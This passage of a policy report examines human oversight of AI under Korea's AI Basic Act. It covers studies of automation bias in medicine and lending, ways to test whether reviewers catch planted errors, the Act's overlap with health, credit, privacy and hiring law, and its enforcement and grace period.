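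Research on credit ratings is closer to the European result. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which people rated companies' credit with an AI that was better at the task than they were. Over three sessions, their own first estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy improved. They still tended to hold on to their first impression, according to a second summary in the same journal. The findings may not apply to personal loans, because the participants rated companies.

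### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments measure errors more directly, because each case has a right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

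Half of the physicians received the chatbot's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second scored 73.3%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap between them on the altered cases was about twice as large as the averages suggest. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste is not an obvious explanation. The trial had no group without AI and no group without training. It shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent the problem, but it can't show whether training reduces it.

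*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment that produced the largest drop, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
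|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then could revise each answer after seeing an AI's answer with links to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

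In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad sources at random, so harder questions might explain both how physicians judged the sources and why they switched to the wrong answer.

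The physicians also often ignored good advice, adopting the AI's answer in only 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right. The study's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time, though they would then have caught none of its errors.

Other studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because their totals include readings where the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists in a trial adopted a wrong AI answer, and did worse as a result, in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate of harm when it was wrong was 10%, which is still far lower than in the mammogram study.

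In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and abandoned a wrong judgment because of correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A company that reports a low rate of harm from AI advice should therefore also report how often the advice was wrong.

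### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these results come from artificial tasks. No patient suffered from a wrong diagnosis, and the participants knew they were in a study. The advice was also wrong far more often than a company would accept in a product, in 12 of 40 mammograms and in three of six cases in Pakistan. Real reviewers meet fewer errors, which limits the harm. But someone who has seen 300 correct scores in a row has probably stopped looking for errors, and a session of an hour or two is too short to measure that loss of attention.

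Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinic trial in which doctors' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. This is evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but comparing notes does not show whether they would have caught a mistake.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compares second readers who checked an AI's opinion with second readers who checked a colleague's. Second readers were better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting and the second readers' corrections did not fully make up for them.

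Evidence from hiring also suggests that managers overrule automated recommendations too often. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues in which managers who overruled the recommendations tended to hire less productive workers. That system was not AI, and productivity is the employer's measure of success. An applicant might care more about whether the process was fair.

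*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the three experiments most relevant to public decisions. Participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. A welfare official who did the same would tend to catch the AI's errors about some groups and miss its errors about others.

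Korean researchers do not seem to have published a test of whether reviewers catch AI errors. The Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* describes the closest study, a virtual-reality experiment in which 48 participants had five seconds to decide what to do when a sinkhole appeared in front of a self-driving car. That experiment concerns trust in a car's choices in a moral dilemma rather than whether a loan officer notices a wrong score. The ministry could fill the gap fairly cheaply by funding a version of the European experiment with Korean recruiters and lenders.

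### Training and experience

In most of the medical studies, experience helps people catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers rated 19 as normal both times. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback on X-rays reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all readers and by 9.6 among students.

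These studies are small, but their results are consistent with those of the mammogram experiment. An employer that has its most junior staff check an AI tool's output risks missing errors.

The evidence for short courses is much weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. Some employers use it in bias training. Those participants chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often. However, the separate comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant, and it measures choices in general rather than resistance to a biased AI. Together with the trial in Pakistan, this suggests that a company should not treat the training in Korea's draft notice as sufficient on its own.

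### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, but still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when the AI was wrong. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The order may matter, but having reviewers answer first does not reliably prevent them from accepting AI errors.

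Hiding the AI's answer altogether looks more promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers clearly helped people on the questions the AI got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

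If a company sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer and shows her the AI's guess, she may adopt it in the cases where her own judgment is most useful. A lender could instead ask the reviewer to confirm the applicant's income and check that the late payments are his before showing her the AI's score.

Explanations have often failed to help people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted others' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Giving them a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI. In the skin study, links to sources may even have made some wrong answers more convincing.

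Explanations may work better when the reviewer has to think them through. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved accuracy. It also cites an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence score helped people judge how far to trust it, though this helps only if the score is reliable.

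### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Counting how often reviewers overrule the AI is not enough to judge how well they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that people who simply comply with an accurate system can look as if they rely on it well.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing 240 loans and is wrong about 24 of them. Two reviewers each go through all 240 and overrule 24.

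| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overruled | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Correct refusals overruled | 4 of 216 | 21 of 216 |
| Errors left at the end | 8 | 42 |

Both have an overrule rate of 10%. Reviewer A removes two thirds of the errors, while Reviewer B leaves more errors than the AI made alone. For a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer reduces the total only if

AI's error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − AI's error rate) × share of correct advice overruled

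If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, she can overrule at most about 5.6% of its correct advice before she introduces more errors than she corrects. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. To improve on a more accurate model, a reviewer must therefore be better at telling its correct advice from its errors.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, though some are often worse than others. A wrong refusal may harm the applicant far more than a wrong approval harms the lender. A lender could reasonably accept some extra bad loans in return for fewer wrong refusals, as long as it decides this openly.

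Wrong refusals are harder to identify, because an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it. Planting test errors avoids this problem. The lender takes an old application whose right answer it knows, attaches a false score, puts it in the reviewer's queue and removes it before any letter goes out. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

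Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share reviewers catch. If they catch 14 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. With 70 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because any reviewer would catch an obvious mistake such as a score of zero for a millionaire. A biased ranking needs a different test, such as comparing the results for men and women over several months.

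Researchers have used planted errors mainly to measure how well reviewers perform, so there is less evidence that regular tests improve their performance. Feedback might help. The professionals in the European experiment complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends providing both feedback and guidance, and continuously monitoring outcomes. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

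A lender whose reviewers miss half of the planted errors should first check whether they have enough time and the right documents. If they still catch too few errors after the lender has fixed any problems with either, it should stop counting the review as a safeguard and limit what the AI is allowed to decide.

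## Where health, finance, employment and privacy law already apply

Other laws covered many high-impact AI systems before the AI Basic Act took effect, and they still do. Under Article 5, the Act is the general law on AI, but special provisions on AI in other laws take precedence. Article 5 also requires lawmakers to keep later AI laws consistent with the Act's purpose.

If another law has no special provision on AI, it applies alongside the AI Basic Act. For example, the ban on sex discrimination in recruitment does not mention AI, so an employer has to obey it whether a person or a model ranks the applicants. Existing regulators also continue to oversee their own fields. DLA Piper expects the Personal Information Protection Commission to handle personal data, while the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act. A company that sells loan-scoring software may have to satisfy both agencies,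 and its customers also answer to the financial regulator.

### When compliance with another law is enough

Under Article 34(3), an operator that has already taken equivalent measures is treated as having met its main duties for high-impact AI. The Act leaves the details to the Enforcement Decree. According to Park, Article 27(5) and Schedule 1 of the Decree apply this rule to four kinds of product. The table also lists the main safety laws and the regulator in each field, though these laws may not exactly match those in the schedule.

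| Product | Main safety laws | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Digital medical products | Digital Medical Products Act; Medical Devices Act | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety |
| Nuclear power facilities | Nuclear Safety Act | Nuclear Safety and Security Commission |
| Self-driving cars | Motor Vehicle Management Act; a separate act on self-driving cars | Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport |
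| Self-navigating ships | A separate act on autonomous ships | Ministry of Oceans and Fisheries |

The operator benefits from the rule only if it complies with the sector's law, and for some products the rule covers only part of Article 34. The rule does not affect the other articles, so the maker of a self-driving taxi still has to check whether the system is high-impact, notify users and make efforts to assess its impact on basic rights. This is sensible, because a vehicle safety test does not show whether the taxi service avoids poorer districts.

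Lending and hiring are not on the list. A lender that is an operator therefore still needs an explanation plan under the AI Basic Act, even if it already explains its credit scores under financial law. It can use much of the same text for both, but complying with one law does not prove it has complied with the other.

### Medical AI

Korea sorts medical devices into four classes by risk. According to Park's summary of the classification guideline, only devices in class 4, the highest-risk class, are high-impact. Software that helps radiologists read scans is usually in class 2 or 3, so much of today's diagnostic AI is probably outside Article 34 even though the Act lists medical devices. The guideline also covers health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene.

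The device laws cover far more products. The Digital Medical Products Act has applied since 24 January 2025, and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's draft enforcement rule, *디지털의료제품법 시행규칙안*, set out how it would work:

- The ministry grades each product by its purpose and potential harm.
- The manufacturer needs a licence for its business, and approval, certification or notification for the product.
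- The manufacturer must meet standards for its facilities, security and quality management, and employ a qualified quality manager.
- Changes to an approved product may need a new approval.

This system is stricter than the AI Basic Act in one important way, because the regulator can keep a product off the market. Under the Act, the operator checks its own product and can start selling it without permission.

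Suppose a company makes class 4 AI software that adjusts an implanted heart device. The device regulator will already have examined the software's risks and test results, so a second risk plan would add little. The AI Basic Act still requires the company to notify users that the product runs on high-impact AI, but the science ministry interprets the user to be the hospital. Medical law requires doctors to explain serious procedures such as surgery to patients, but it does not specifically require them to mention AI.

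The AI Basic Act could matter more for software that is not a medical device. A system that allocates emergency department beds may count as hospital administration software, in which case no device regulator would examine it before use. If staff cannot actively intervene in its decisions, Article 34 may be the main source of its supplier's safety duties.

### Nuclear plants and transport

The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission licenses nuclear plants, and a plant operator generally needs the commission's approval to make significant changes to safety equipment. An AI system that controlled reactor cooling would very likely need this approval. The case for letting nuclear law replace Article 34 is therefore strong.

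Nuclear law mainly regulates the company that runs the plant, while Article 34 applies to the company that supplies the AI. Article 34(3) refers to measures that the AI operator itself has taken, so a software supplier may not be able to rely on tests and procedures that the power company carried out for its own licence. The supplier should at least keep copies of them and record which Article 34 duty each one meets.

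Existing vehicle law matches the AI Basic Act more closely for car makers, because the company that builds the self-driving system often also has to show that the vehicle is safe. Korea lets manufacturers self-certify that ordinary models meet its safety standards, and the transport ministry can investigate defects and order recalls. Self-driving cars also have their own rules on permits and performance.

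The Decree's choice of vehicles is harder to explain. Park reports that the classification guideline also covers self-navigating aircraft and certain railway systems, but he does not list either among the products that get relief. Experienced safety regulators already oversee both industries. If the schedule does omit them, a supplier of AI for trains has to prepare a full set of Article 34 measures on top of its railway safety work, while a supplier of AI for ships may not have to.

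### Rights over fully automated decisions

The laws on devices, reactors and vehicles mostly regulate products before use, while privacy law gives rights to the people whose data the AI processes. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang Seung-yub, Korea Labor Institute, 2025) identifies Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act as the provision that protects people's consent and right to know when organisations use AI.

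Article 37-2 has applied since March 2024. It covers decisions that a completely automated system, with or without AI, makes by processing personal data. The person concerned can:

- ask the organisation to explain the decision;
- give her own view and ask for a review;
- reject the decision if it significantly affects her rights or duties.

The organisation must respond unless it has a good reason not to. If the person affected validly rejects the decision, the organisation must either stop applying it or have a human process the case again. The organisation must also publish the criteria and procedures for its automated decisions and how it processes the data.

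The right to reject a decision does not apply if the decision is based on the person's consent, a legal requirement or the steps needed to make or perform a contract with her. Most loan and job applications involve consent or a possible contract, so applicants can usually ask for an explanation and a review but not reject the decision.

Article 37-2 has an advantage over the AI Basic Act because it applies to whoever uses the data to make the decision. It does not matter whether a bank built its scoring model or bought it, or whether an employer counts as a "user" of AI. Lee Kwang-wook makes a similar point about internal AI in 이 (2026), *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*: privacy risks remain even if a company is not an operator. He advises companies to list every AI tool they use, including those that staff use without permission, and to record the data that goes into each, its effect on decisions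 and any human review. Such a list would help with all of these laws, because each depends on facts that the science ministry's categories do not capture.

### One refused loan

Lending is also covered by Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Use and Protection Act, which lets a person ask a lender or credit bureau whether a computer alone assessed her. If so, she can ask for the result, the main criteria and the underlying data. She can also submit information in her favour, have wrong data corrected and ask for a new assessment. The lender can refuse in some cases, for instance if her request would make it hard to do business with her at all. Where this law and Article 37-2 overlap, the credit law generally takes precedence because it is more specific.

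This example returns to the customer whom a lender refused with a score of 580. Some of the late payments on her record belong to someone else, and the lender accepts that it is an operator and that she is its user. The table compares her position when the AI refuses her automatically with her position when a clerk reads the file and makes the final decision.

| What she wants | Law | AI decides alone | Clerk really decides |
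|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before applying that the lender uses AI | AI Basic Act, Article 31 | Yes | Yes, if the system is still high-impact |
| An explanation under the lender's published plan | AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Yes, if the plan offers one | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The criteria and data behind her score | Credit law, Article 36-2 | Yes | Arguably |
| Correct data and a new score | Credit law, Article 36-2 | Yes | Arguably |
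| An explanation or review of an automated decision | Privacy law, Article 37-2 | Yes, where the credit law does not already cover it | No |
| To reject the automated decision | Privacy law, Article 37-2 | Usually no | No |

If the lender successfully argued that it was neither a developer nor a deployer because its system was in-house, the first two rows would no longer apply, but the others would. The AI Basic Act mainly adds the notice. The older laws are more useful to this customer because they let her demand an answer from the lender.

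The right-hand column depends on what the clerk does. Article 37-2 covers only *completely* automated decisions, so it does not apply if the clerk reviews the case carefully. It should still apply if the clerk clicks "approve" on every result without reading anything, since the computer still made the decision. In its guidance, the privacy commission also looks for real human involvement. But the lender has all the evidence, and the customer cannot see how long the clerk spent on her file.

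The credit law may apply more broadly because it covers the automated *assessment*. If a computer calculated the 580 points without human help, she can argue that Article 36-2 still covers the score even though a clerk decided on the loan. The lender could reply that the clerk's review was part of the assessment.

In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Korea could take the same approach in its privacy law. Otherwise, a weak human review can reduce the customer's rights without improving the decision.

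The clerk's involvement matters less under the AI Basic Act, because the classification guideline covers some loan reviews in which AI only influences the decision. The Act can therefore still require the notice and the explanation plan when a human makes the decision and the applicant loses her rights under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act.

The Financial Services Commission also published AI guidelines for the financial sector in 2021. They apply to financial companies that use AI in services for customers, including banks that build their own models. Under the guidelines, these companies should set ethical principles, assign responsibility for their AI and manage its risks from design to daily use. The guidelines are not binding law, and a customer who is refused a service cannot enforce them in court.

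### Hiring

Korean hiring law regulates automated decisions much less. The Fair Hiring Procedure Act applies to employers with at least 30 regular employees. It forbids false job advertisements, restricts questions about topics such as appearance, birthplace, and marital status, and requires employers to tell applicants the result. It does not require employers to explain rejections, disclose that AI scored an applicant, or test the AI for bias.

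Other laws ban discrimination by sex, age and disability, and they apply to an AI ranking as they would to a recruiter's own choice. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can invoke them. The applicant whom the car-parts manufacturer rejected sees only her own result, so she cannot tell whether the tool marked down other women who took career breaks. The Fair Hiring Procedure Act does not require the manufacturer to compare results for men and women.

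Privacy law can fill part of this gap. In the earlier example, no recruiter considered the 950 applicants below the top 50. They could have a good case for an explanation and a review under Article 37-2, even though the manufacturer owes them no duties under the AI Basic Act. An applicant in the top 50 who was rejected after a recruiter read her file probably could not use that article.

Job applicants can have less protection than loan applicants. According to Park, the classification guideline treats *fully automated* hiring as high-impact, so a real human decision can end both the duties under the AI Basic Act and the rights under Article 37-2. No equivalent of the credit law gives the applicant the criteria behind her score. She may not need them if the human review works well, but the experiments on human supervision suggest that it often does not.

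The Fair Hiring Procedure Act does not apply to employers with fewer than 30 employees, although privacy law and the bans on discrimination generally still do. The Act also offers little help with software that allocates shifts or ranks staff after hiring. The summer's bill on AI in personnel management, which 안 reported, would address such software through the AI Basic Act instead of employment law.

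### Too many rules or too few

Park thinks an AI law for all sectors is likely to duplicate existing rules because AI usually causes harms that are already familiar in each sector. A wrong diagnosis is a medical problem whether a doctor or a program makes it. A common set of duties can also be unsuitable for some systems, for instance if it applies fairness standards to a reactor controller.

He finds the same problem in consumer protection. The AI Basic Act's duties to users can overlap with laws on e-commerce and online networks, and in January 2026 the media and communications regulator claimed in published guidance that telecommunications law broadly covers AI services too. A small firm that subscribes to an AI tool could therefore have several overlapping protections against its supplier.

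In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a 2025 report for the US think tank ITIF, Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar argue that duties such as those for high-impact AI add more administrative work than accountability. This is a fair criticism of requiring a second risk plan for an approved heart device. It is less convincing for lending, where a document stating the main criteria can help a customer find a mistake.

Yang, by contrast, argues that the Act barely deals with social security, where AI may help officials find people in need, select recipients and detect fraud. Korean welfare systems can draw on data about people's work, property and unpaid phone bills. Someone could lose their income because a fraud detector is biased, and constant monitoring could harm people's privacy even if every result were correct. Yang wants the rules to name social security, require checks for bias and involve the health and welfare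 ministry.

His claim that the Act contains almost nothing on the subject is slightly overstated. The Act's list of areas includes public bodies' decisions on eligibility for public services, which plainly covers many benefits. But he was writing in September 2025, before the final guideline narrowed this coverage. In Park's summary, the guideline covers certain *fully automated* public services, so it may not cover a benefit decision that an official signs.

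Privacy law does not fully close this gap, because Article 37-2 excludes automated decisions that administrative agencies make under the general law on public administration. A welfare applicant can therefore have weaker rights over an automated refusal than a bank customer, although she can usually challenge the agency's decision through an administrative appeal or in court.

The newer Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration should help. Park notes that it will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027. This requirement is firmer than Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, and it puts the duty on the agency that knows how it uses the system.

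The complaints about duplication and gaps are both justified, but for different kinds of AI. Duplication is most likely where a regulator already approves a product, as with medical devices and nuclear plants. The gaps are mostly in decisions about individuals, especially in hiring and welfare. Cutting the AI Basic Act's duties equally in every sector would reduce duplication but leave job and welfare applicants with even less protection.

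### The legislative framework of 6 November 2026

On 6 November 2026, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy approved a framework for ministries to follow when they draft or amend AI laws. The council wanted more consistency because lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, according to *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026). The previous National Assembly produced 170 in four years, so the monthly rate has more than quadrupled.

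The main rule is to amend the AI Basic Act, another existing law or the detailed rules under them before proposing a new AI statute. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, also describes how the framework treats particular cases:

| Subject | Approach |
|---|---|
| Defence and national security | Consider separate laws first, because the AI Basic Act excludes these fields |
| AI data centres and similar industrial needs | Allow separate laws if industry needs them quickly |
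| Rules for companies | Clarify existing standards in preference to adding duties |
| Misuse that threatens life, physical safety or basic rights | Legislate quickly if the danger is real and existing laws cannot deal with it |

Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (전자신문, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026). For high-impact AI, the approach could reduce duplication without a new law. For example, the ministry could add trains and aircraft to the Decree's list of equivalent measures, or let lenders count their explanations under credit law towards their explanation plans.

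The framework is less likely to help close the gaps in current law. An amendment to the Fair Hiring Procedure Act could require employers to disclose AI scoring, and an amendment to Article 37-2 could cover decisions that AI heavily influences. Both would fit the framework's preference for using existing laws, but they would add duties for companies, which it discourages. A ministry could still justify them as a response to threats to basic rights if it can show that current law does not deal with those threats.

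September's bill on explanations and reviews in public services is a test case because its sponsors proposed a separate special law. The framework suggests putting the same rights in the AI Basic Act or privacy law instead, which would be simpler for companies and citizens as long as none of the rights were lost.

The framework guides ministries but does not bind the National Assembly, whose members can still propose new AI statutes. Park cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6% of Korea's primary laws, but he adds that ministries often get lawmakers to introduce bills for them. The council plans to monitor how ministries apply the framework, so it may influence some of those bills.

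## Investigations, orders, fines and the grace period

Before the ministry can fine a company for neglecting its Article 34 duties on high-impact AI, it must establish the breach and order the company to stop or correct it. It can impose a fine only if the company ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$21,000. For now, the ministry is investigating only the most serious cases.

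### How an investigation starts

According to Shin & Kim, Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it discovers or suspects a breach, or when it receives a report or complaint. Complaints matter most to people who are not users, such as the rejected job applicant, who can report that nobody seems to supervise the ranking tool.

Officials can demand data, visit the company and examine its business records, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. These powers cover the Article 34 duties, the labelling of generative AI output and the safety of very large models. For example, an inspector checking how staff supervise a waterworks' dosing controller might ask for the supervisor's training record, a log of each time staff took over, and proof that the emergency stop works.

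It is unclear whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley lists this among the breaches that can lead to a fine. The Future of Privacy Forum and the law firm BKL, which cites Article 43(1) for its list, do not. If the shorter lists are complete, a company could obstruct an investigation without risking a fine under the Act, and the ministry would have to prove the breach from other evidence before it could issue an order.

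Lawmakers had little time to consider Article 40. Asia Economy, a Korean business newspaper, reported that the ministry added it at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024 and that the subcommittee dealt with it the same day.

### Which breaches lead to a fine

| Breach | Article | Fine without an earlier order? | Fine for ignoring an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior notice that a service uses high-impact or generative AI | 31(1) | Yes | Not needed |
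| No domestic representative, where a foreign company needs one | 36 | Yes | Not needed |
| No risk plan, explanation plan or user protection plan | 34(1) | No | Yes |
| No human supervision | 34(1) | No | Yes |
| No records of the measures taken | 34(1) | No | Yes |
| No label on generative AI output | 31(2) and (3) | No | Yes |
| No safety measures for a very large model | 32 | No | Yes |
| No review of whether a system is high-impact | 33 | No | No clear route |
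| No impact assessment | 35 | No | No clear route |

In Park's translation, Article 34(1) lists human supervision fourth among the measures that operators must take for "safety and trustworthiness". The Future of Privacy Forum lists these measures among the matters the ministry can investigate, but not among the three breaches that Article 43 punishes with a fine. The third breach is noncompliance with an order, so a company with no human supervision risks a fine only if it fails to comply with an order.

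This produces an odd ranking. A lender that leaves one sentence off its application form can be fined immediately, while a supplier that lets an AI control chlorine doses unsupervised first gets a chance to correct the problem. A reasonable explanation is that a missing notice is easy to identify, whereas the Act does not define adequate supervision and the operator-duties notice is still a draft. With an order, the company at least learns what the ministry expects before it has to pay a fine.

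The disadvantage is that an order covers only future conduct. A supplier could run its hiring tool without supervision for two years, appoint a supervisor the week an order arrives, and pay no fine. Companies that expect to obey any order therefore have little financial reason to comply with the Act before they receive one.

Even ignoring an order may cost a company less than obeying it. In the earlier lending example, a careful review of all 1,200 daily files needed 18 reviewers instead of four. If each of the 14 extra reviewers cost 50 million won a year, obeying an order to carry out that review would cost 700 million won a year, or 23 times the maximum fine. The ministry could presumably issue another order and fine the lender again, but it would have to do so many times a year before obeying became cheaper.

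A stop order is a more serious threat than a fine. Cooley reports that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A supplier whose only product is a hiring tool could lose far more than 30 million won in a month without sales, and its customers might not return. But the maximum penalty for ignoring a stop order is also 30 million won, so the order would work best on companies that care about their reputation or sell to public bodies.

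Korea's general law on administrative fines also bars authorities from fining someone who believed, with good reason, that their conduct was lawful. A supplier that wrongly classified its tool as not high-impact, and therefore gave no notice, could rely on this rule if it had kept a careful record of its review.

### What the grace period suspends

Several politicians wanted to amend the law to delay enforcement. In April 2025, Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party and 13 other lawmakers introduced a bill to postpone enforcement for three years, but Park reports that it failed to win support in committee. That July, Bae Kyung-hoon, then the nominee for science minister, told his confirmation hearing that he supported an amendment to suspend the fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). The ministry under Bae instead announced a grace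 period of at least one year.

The provisions on fines are therefore in force, and the grace period is only a promise about how the ministry will use them. According to Shin & Kim, it covers investigations, corrective orders and fines. The duties still apply, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo stressed in August. The privacy commission and other regulators keep their powers, and the ministry's promise does not prevent anyone from suing a company.

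According to Park, the promise has an exception: the ministry will still investigate significant cases such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The International Trade Administration says only that investigations will generally wait "except in exceptional cases". Deaths from contaminated water would clearly qualify. A hiring tool that marked down thousands of women might, since discrimination violates a basic right, but the ministry decides what is serious enough. An investigation into a missing risk plan would almost certainly have to wait until someone was harmed or the grace period ended, although the best time to correct the problem is before it causes harm.

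The Ministry of Science and ICT argues that companies need time and help to prepare. In its November 2025 announcement, it promised to help them meet their duties during the grace period. According to BKL, the ministry also wanted to minimise disruption in the early stages. This argument was sound in January 2026, when companies had received the final Decree only the day before it took effect. It is a weaker reason for leaving the simplest duty, disclosing that a service uses high-impact AI, unenforced for a whole year, because companies don't need that long to write the notice.

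No investigation, order or fine under the Act had become public by early December 2026. This is to be expected during a grace period, and it is weak evidence of how many companies comply. The ministry could also be handling cases privately.

### What happens after January 2027

The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, but the ministry does not appear to have announced an end date or an extension. The ministry has opened an early review of the Act in which industry, academics and civil society can discuss changes, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

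If the grace period ended in January but the ministry did not finish revising the guidelines until June, companies could face orders based on advice it was about to replace. It would be fairer to start with the clear duties, enforcing prior notice and the appointment of domestic representatives from January. The ministry could then start investigating supervision and risk plans three or four months after the new guidelines come out.

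Waiting for every revision to finish would be a mistake, because another one usually follows. On 24 August 2026, the software lobby BSA asked the ministry not to adopt its notice on very large models until it had finished the wider work on revising the Act. Companies understandably dislike preparing for rules that may change. But if each review delays the detailed rules, and their absence justifies delaying enforcement, the grace period could last for years.

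Companies also risk fines for breaches that continue after the grace period ends. Korean authorities can generally impose an administrative fine for up to five years after a breach is over. The ministry would look unreasonable if it fined a company for conduct it had said it would tolerate, but a lender that still gives no notice in February 2027 could not rely on that promise. A short statement that the ministry will not fine companies for past breaches they have corrected would give them a reason to act now.

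### When a foreign company needs a representative

The Act applies to companies abroad if their AI affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company with no address or place of business in the country has to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these thresholds, as the International Trade Administration and Park set them out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$660 million) in the previous year;
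- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine under the Act, which the International Trade Administration limits to fines for ignoring an order.

The company must appoint the domestic representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry. For high-impact AI, the representative can ask the ministry to confirm a system's classification and helps the company carry out its Article 34 measures, but does not replace the person who supervises the AI. Cooley adds that the representative is responsible for answering government enquiries.

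Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer who reviewed the September 2025 draft Decree for IAPP, complained that the thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the first threshold and perhaps the third, but under the second, even a specialist firm with US$7 million in AI revenue would need a representative.

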